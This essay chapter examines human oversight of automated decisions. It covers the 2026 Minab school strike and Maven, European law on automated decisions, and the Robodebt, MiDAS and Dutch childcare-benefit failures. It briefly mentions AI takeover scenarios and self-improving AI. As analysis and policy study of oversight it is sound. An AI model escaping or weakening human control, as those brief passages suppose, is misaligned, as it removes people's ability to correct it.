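The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest targets and help staff rank them. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. Planning that used to take hours or days now takes minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces after 38 days.

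On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported that 157 people died, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood on a site that had been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's military.

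Early accounts blamed people. Former military officials told Albergotti in March that the base had probably been on a target list that analysts compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and business listings included the school, but the analysts either missed this or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thought AI would have been less likely to make that mistake. Just Security likewise describes reports that officers set the coordinates from outdated data without checking current images.

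Later reporting attributed a larger role to the software. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the recommended targets. They said some staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. According to the same report, which EconoTimes summarises, specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts.

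The two accounts are compatible. Analysts could have left an old entry in a database, Maven could have turned it into a recommendation, and staff could have trusted the recommendation more than they would have trusted the old entry.

American officials have said little about how the school came to be bombed. On 7 March, President Trump said, without giving evidence, that Iran had bombed it, according to ProPublica. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the region, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June, Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Other officials told *The New York Times* that the bombing was "human error" regardless of how the military had selected the target, according to Futurism. In September, the UN mission concluded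 that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

The companies have also pointed to human decision-makers. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he too believed a person had made the final decision.

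Petraeus is probably right, but making the final call shows only that a person had formal authority. It is still unknown who approved the target, how long they looked at it, what Maven showed them and whether they had any practical way to discover the school. It is also unknown whether officers working from the same list without Maven would have struck the site anyway. The Pentagon's findings might answer some of these questions. According to KEYT, members of Congress said in July that an investigator had submitted a first version in April and that Cooper's command had held on to it. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November.

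At an hour each, carefully reviewing 1,000 targets would take 125 people an eight-hour day. But analysts prepared many targets in advance and large teams shared the work, so the pace alone doesn't prove that nobody checked. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to review the targets they receive. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thought that checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine decides.

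The mistake at Minab seems to have been factual. There is no sign that any person or program weighed the children's lives against the value of the base and chose the base. Because the record labelled the target as military, the question never came up. The moral choice, of the kind Rudner described, came earlier, when commanders decided how much checking to require before a strike. A faster system lets commanders check more carefully in the same time or strike more targets with the same care, but the software doesn't make that choice for them.

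More automation might have helped. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts think an automatic comparison with public maps could flag sites like the school for a person to review. Such a check would support real human authority over the decision, because it would give the approver a reason to stop that the database did not provide.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

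The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole. A bank could have an employee sign whatever a program recommends and argue that a human decided. European data protection authorities rejected this argument in 2018 guidelines, which require meaningful involvement, rather than a token gesture, from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her, and she wanted to know how the agency had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The lender could say that its decision wasn't fully automated, and it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. If both arguments had succeeded, neither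 company would have owed her the protection of Article 22.

The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The ruling comes close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between the formal right to decide and actual control over the decision, because it applies even when the lender keeps the formal right.

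The court didn't specify how strong is too strong, and agreement rates alone can't settle the question. A loan officer who follows 470 of 480 scores may have studied every file and agreed with nearly all the scores. Showing that she relied on them requires knowing what she would have decided without them. A bank could learn this by withholding the score in a random sample of cases.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

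None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley (2026). Leaseurope (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The stand-alone group includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement (Shumaker, *EU AI Act*, 2026). The Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, so it wouldn't cover one like Maven if a European army used it only for those purposes.

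Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee. An office could train an official thoroughly, warn her about automation bias, let her reject any recommendation, and then send her 480 cases a day. A regulator could reasonably argue that oversight at that pace isn't effective, but only from the article's general wording. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since experts were no better protected than novices in the study of hidden bias.

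In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. He thinks the policies can do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let agencies shift the blame to front-line staff. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight. The agency's case would then go to public review.

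An agency could produce much of that evidence cheaply by slipping recommendations it knows are wrong into an official's queue, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. That test wouldn't detect the shift in priorities that Green and Chen found. To detect it, the agency would have to give officials similar cases with and without the score and compare the thresholds they apply.

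## Whether decisions handed over can be taken back

If the people who approve a system's decisions fail to catch its mistakes, the institution can still stop using the system. Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan have each withdrawn a system that helped officials wrongly accuse people of fraud or of owing money. In all three places the pressure to withdraw it came largely from outside the agency, and by then tens or hundreds of thousands of people had been accused.

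### Two governments that averaged people's pay

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme compared the income people had reported with tax records and sent debt notices to those whose figures didn't match. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, so the scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

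Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits and gets a bill for not declaring it. The commission's expert on the method wrote in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and people who don't work standard full-time hours.

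The arithmetic contained a value judgment about who should bear the risk when a debt was uncertain. Demanding money from everyone who might owe it treats a missed overpayment as worse than a false debt. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted the commission's finding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces a passage in which the commission contrasted two attitudes to welfare. One accepts that many citizens will need support at some point in their lives, while the other treats them as a cost to reduce.

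Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023).

Officials had plenty of warning about the scheme. It was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the department went on averaging other people's income. The inquiry also heard evidence that officials ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal, according to The New Daily. The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged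 income in November 2019, the same year the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful, and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

Michigan had already made a similar mistake. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud, decide cases and collect penalties. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, the software spread three months' earnings evenly over 13 weeks if an employer hadn't itemised a worker's pay by week. It then flagged anyone who seemed to have worked while claiming benefits and sent them a questionnaire, often to an old address or an online account they no longer checked.

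Anyone who didn't answer the form within 10 or 14 days was found guilty of fraud by default. The form asked people why they believed they were entitled to benefits, and the software also found fraud whenever someone ticked "I needed the money", even if they had denied giving false information on purpose. One woman, Patti Jo Cahoo, was told to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

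Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no means of judging. Its rules set a very low standard of evidence for punishing someone. At least one contractor, CSG, wanted the standard lowered, and recommended automation to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too harsh on claimants. Removing officials' discretion was part of the plan in Michigan, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about it as a side effect of replacing officials.

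### What Michigan could and could not undo

Claimants sued Michigan state officials in April 2015. That August, after MiDAS had been deciding potential fraud cases for 22 months, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud decisions. From then on, it required trained staff to review every potential fraud case, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

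The state then went back over the old cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed:

| Who had handled the case | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 decisions were reversed. In most of these cases, the person had been overpaid but hadn't tried to cheat. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the better-known error rate of 93 per cent, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

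It is unclear how many findings the computer made alone. The review attributes 64 per cent to the program, while the federal court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8 per cent could have been fully automatic. The figures probably use different definitions, since a staff member might only click to record that no reply had arrived. Staff who did decide cases could use the same decision rules as the software. In one batch of cases with some staff involvement, 72 per cent of the reversals involved averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017). Adding a person therefore helped less than changing the rules did.

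Compensation took much longer than switching the system off. Grant Bauserman, the named plaintiff in the main lawsuit, received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time. The agency seized his tax refund anyway, then cancelled the finding and returned the money in September 2015 (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2022). The Michigan Supreme Court did not confirm until July 2022 that people in his position could seek damages. A $20 million settlement followed that October, but a time limit on claims excluded anyone from whom the state had first taken money before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). A judge approved the settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

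Michigan took back one decision from MiDAS, whether a person had committed fraud, but kept using the rest of the software. In November 2022, the agency chose a contractor to replace MiDAS (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system*), and the new system started only on 9 November 2026. It too will automate routine work, so that staff have more time for complicated claims (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*).

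### A Dutch filter that used nationality

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefits by the risk that they were incorrect. Officials still examined cases themselves, but the model's scores determined which ones, because officials checked the applications with the highest scores, according to a blog post that the AI Incident Database reprints. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that one of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

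Using nationality this way means suspecting people because of what others of the same nationality have done. Amnesty, quoted in Dutch News (2021), described this as accepting generalisations from some individuals to a whole group. Even if the statistics were sound, this would be a value judgment, because someone would still have to decide whether honest foreign parents should face more checks than honest Dutch ones.

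Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. Complaints often failed because the country's highest administrative court upheld judgments against the parents, according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). It is uncertain how many of these parents the model had selected. BTW Media notes that selection was not a final decision and that the findings about nationality don't establish what happened in every file. The model made some parents more likely to be investigated, but people and courts upheld the repayment demands.

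The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018 (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The regulator later fined it €2.75 million (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*), and the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

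Other agencies kept using similar methods. The regulator warned that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a state commission urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile citizens for fraud and crime.

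### Why credit scoring stayed

American lenders have used general-purpose credit scores since 1989, and nobody has forced them to stop. A score estimates how likely a borrower is to fall behind on payments. The lender chooses the cut-off, and so decides how many reliable people to refuse to avoid one default.

Borrowers can complain more effectively than Michigan's claimants could. American law lets them dispute errors in their records, requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and forbids lenders to consider race, sex or marital status. Legislators have therefore taken back some of the value judgments in lending while leaving the scores in place. The European ruling on SCHUFA likewise protected borrowers without abolishing scoring. Complaints of this kind can make a system last longer by getting errors corrected that would otherwise turn people against it.

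Competition also makes it hard for lenders to give up credit scores. Suppose 100 people each want to borrow $1,000 for a year, and 10 of them will repay nothing. Ignoring other costs, a lender that can't tell them apart breaks even at about 11 per cent interest. A rival uses a score to pick out 50 people, only one of whom will default, so it can break even at about 2 per cent. If those 50 go to the rival, the first lender is left with the other 50, nine of whom will default, and has to charge about 22 per cent to break even. A lender that gives up scoring while its rivals keep it therefore loses its safest customers. Governments don't face this pressure when they give up a fraud-detection system, because they don't lose citizens to other governments as a result.

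| System | What complaints achieved | Who could do the work without it | What giving it up would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Tribunals rejected averaging in individual cases, but the scheme continued | Staff who could ask for proof of actual earnings | The savings in the budget |
| MiDAS | About 7% of fraud findings went through an appeal; many people learned of theirs too late | Trained staff, who took over in 2015 | Speed, and income from penalties |
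| Dutch model | Courts often sided with the tax authority | Officials, who already examined the files | A quick way to choose which files to check |
| Credit scoring | Borrowers can correct their records | Loan officers, though probably not for every application | The safest customers, if rivals keep their scores |

Individual complaints did not end any of the three public systems. Somebody had to challenge each scheme as a whole, which was easier because the harm had left evidence. Each person had a letter demanding a specific sum. Michigan's software recorded who or what had completed each stage of a case. The mediator in the Bauserman lawsuit used detailed state records to work out how many people the system had affected and how much money the state had taken. Lending decisions leave less evidence. When a bank refuses someone who would have repaid, neither side learns that the refusal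 was a mistake, so no review could produce a figure like Michigan's 85 per cent.

Credit scoring may also have lasted because it is better than what came before. Loan officers who relied on their own impressions could favour people like themselves. A system's survival for decades doesn't show that people can't remove it.

A system can also remain in use without competitors. Several other EU countries have used fraud-risk scoring, but no public authority in those countries has carried out an investigation like the Dutch one, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*. Those systems may be fairer than the Dutch one, or their faults may have gone undocumented.

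### Promises to keep people in control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham seems to want these principles settled before Britain passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

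Burnham's main warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction, which is closer to the takeover scenarios than to a benefits office's use of automation. The compact could still affect ordinary delegation, depending on what it requires. A promise of human oversight alone would have done little in Michigan, where investigators had handled more than 22,000 of the cases, or in the Netherlands, where officials checked the files. Disclosure and independent checks are closer to what ended those schemes. But the Australian government kept its scheme going for three years after the faults were public, so disclosure may not be enough unless someone can order a halt.

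Companies have said even less about keeping decisions in human hands. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a sample of 100 from the next 900, checking whether they acknowledged the 24 risks that experts had rated in the team's earlier survey. Only four of the largest 100 acknowledged loss of human agency, which includes delegating key decisions to AI, while 41 acknowledged discrimination. None of the sampled 100 mentioned loss of agency. The team therefore estimates that 0.4 per cent of the top 1,000 acknowledge it, with an upper bound of about 3 per cent.

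These figures count only what companies acknowledge, which may differ from what they do. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported some measure against AI risks but rarely specified which risk it addressed, so outsiders can't tell how many of those measures, if any, protect human decision-making. A company may also train staff to work without its AI and not disclose it. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because their shares weren't publicly traded.

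Still, the gap between 41 companies and four is large. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks that harm other people. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of discrimination can sue. But when a firm's managers gradually stop making their own decisions, no particular person has a claim, and the firm may be more profitable for years.

### From one agency to a whole economy

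The three withdrawals support Jedlička's view that people fight back when technology harms them and sometimes win. They don't show how often this happens, because these systems are well known for having failed in public. They also don't test Kulveit and colleagues' fear that the institutions that correct one another could all come to depend on AI. The judges who ruled on Robodebt, for example, didn't rely on the department's software to decide whether the scheme was lawful.

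All three systems were also much simpler than current AI. Anyone can understand why dividing a year's pay by 26 gives the wrong answer for a student, and a regulator can look for a nationality field in a database. But a language model's tendency to favour younger patients, for example, isn't written in a single rule that a court could strike out. People would have to find it by testing the model on many cases, as researchers did with the choice between kidney patients.

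Michigan's reviewers could also settle most cases by checking a fact, such as whether a person had earned money in a given week. A more capable system might get nearly all such facts right and still punish honest mistakes more harshly than residents would want. Reviewers looking for factual errors would then find little to reverse. The Dutch case is more encouraging, because the regulator objected to the use of nationality itself, whether or not it predicted fraud. The regulator could do this because the law already prohibited that kind of discrimination. For many value judgments, such as whose message an assistant should put first, there is no such law.

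Withdrawing a system also requires people who can take over its decisions. In 2015, less than two years after the launch, Michigan had staff who could judge fraud cases. After twenty years there might be few such people left, given the evidence that skills can fade without practice.

Even a planned replacement can be disruptive. To install its new software in November 2026, the Michigan agency closed its website, phone lines and local offices for a week, and claimants who missed the deadline before the closure risked late payments, according to Briscoe's *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* (2026). The closure involved only one agency, which had four years to prepare. If banks, employers and public offices all relied on the same few AI models, withdrawing a faulty one could interrupt their work at the same time, unless they had kept other systems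 or trained people ready to replace it.
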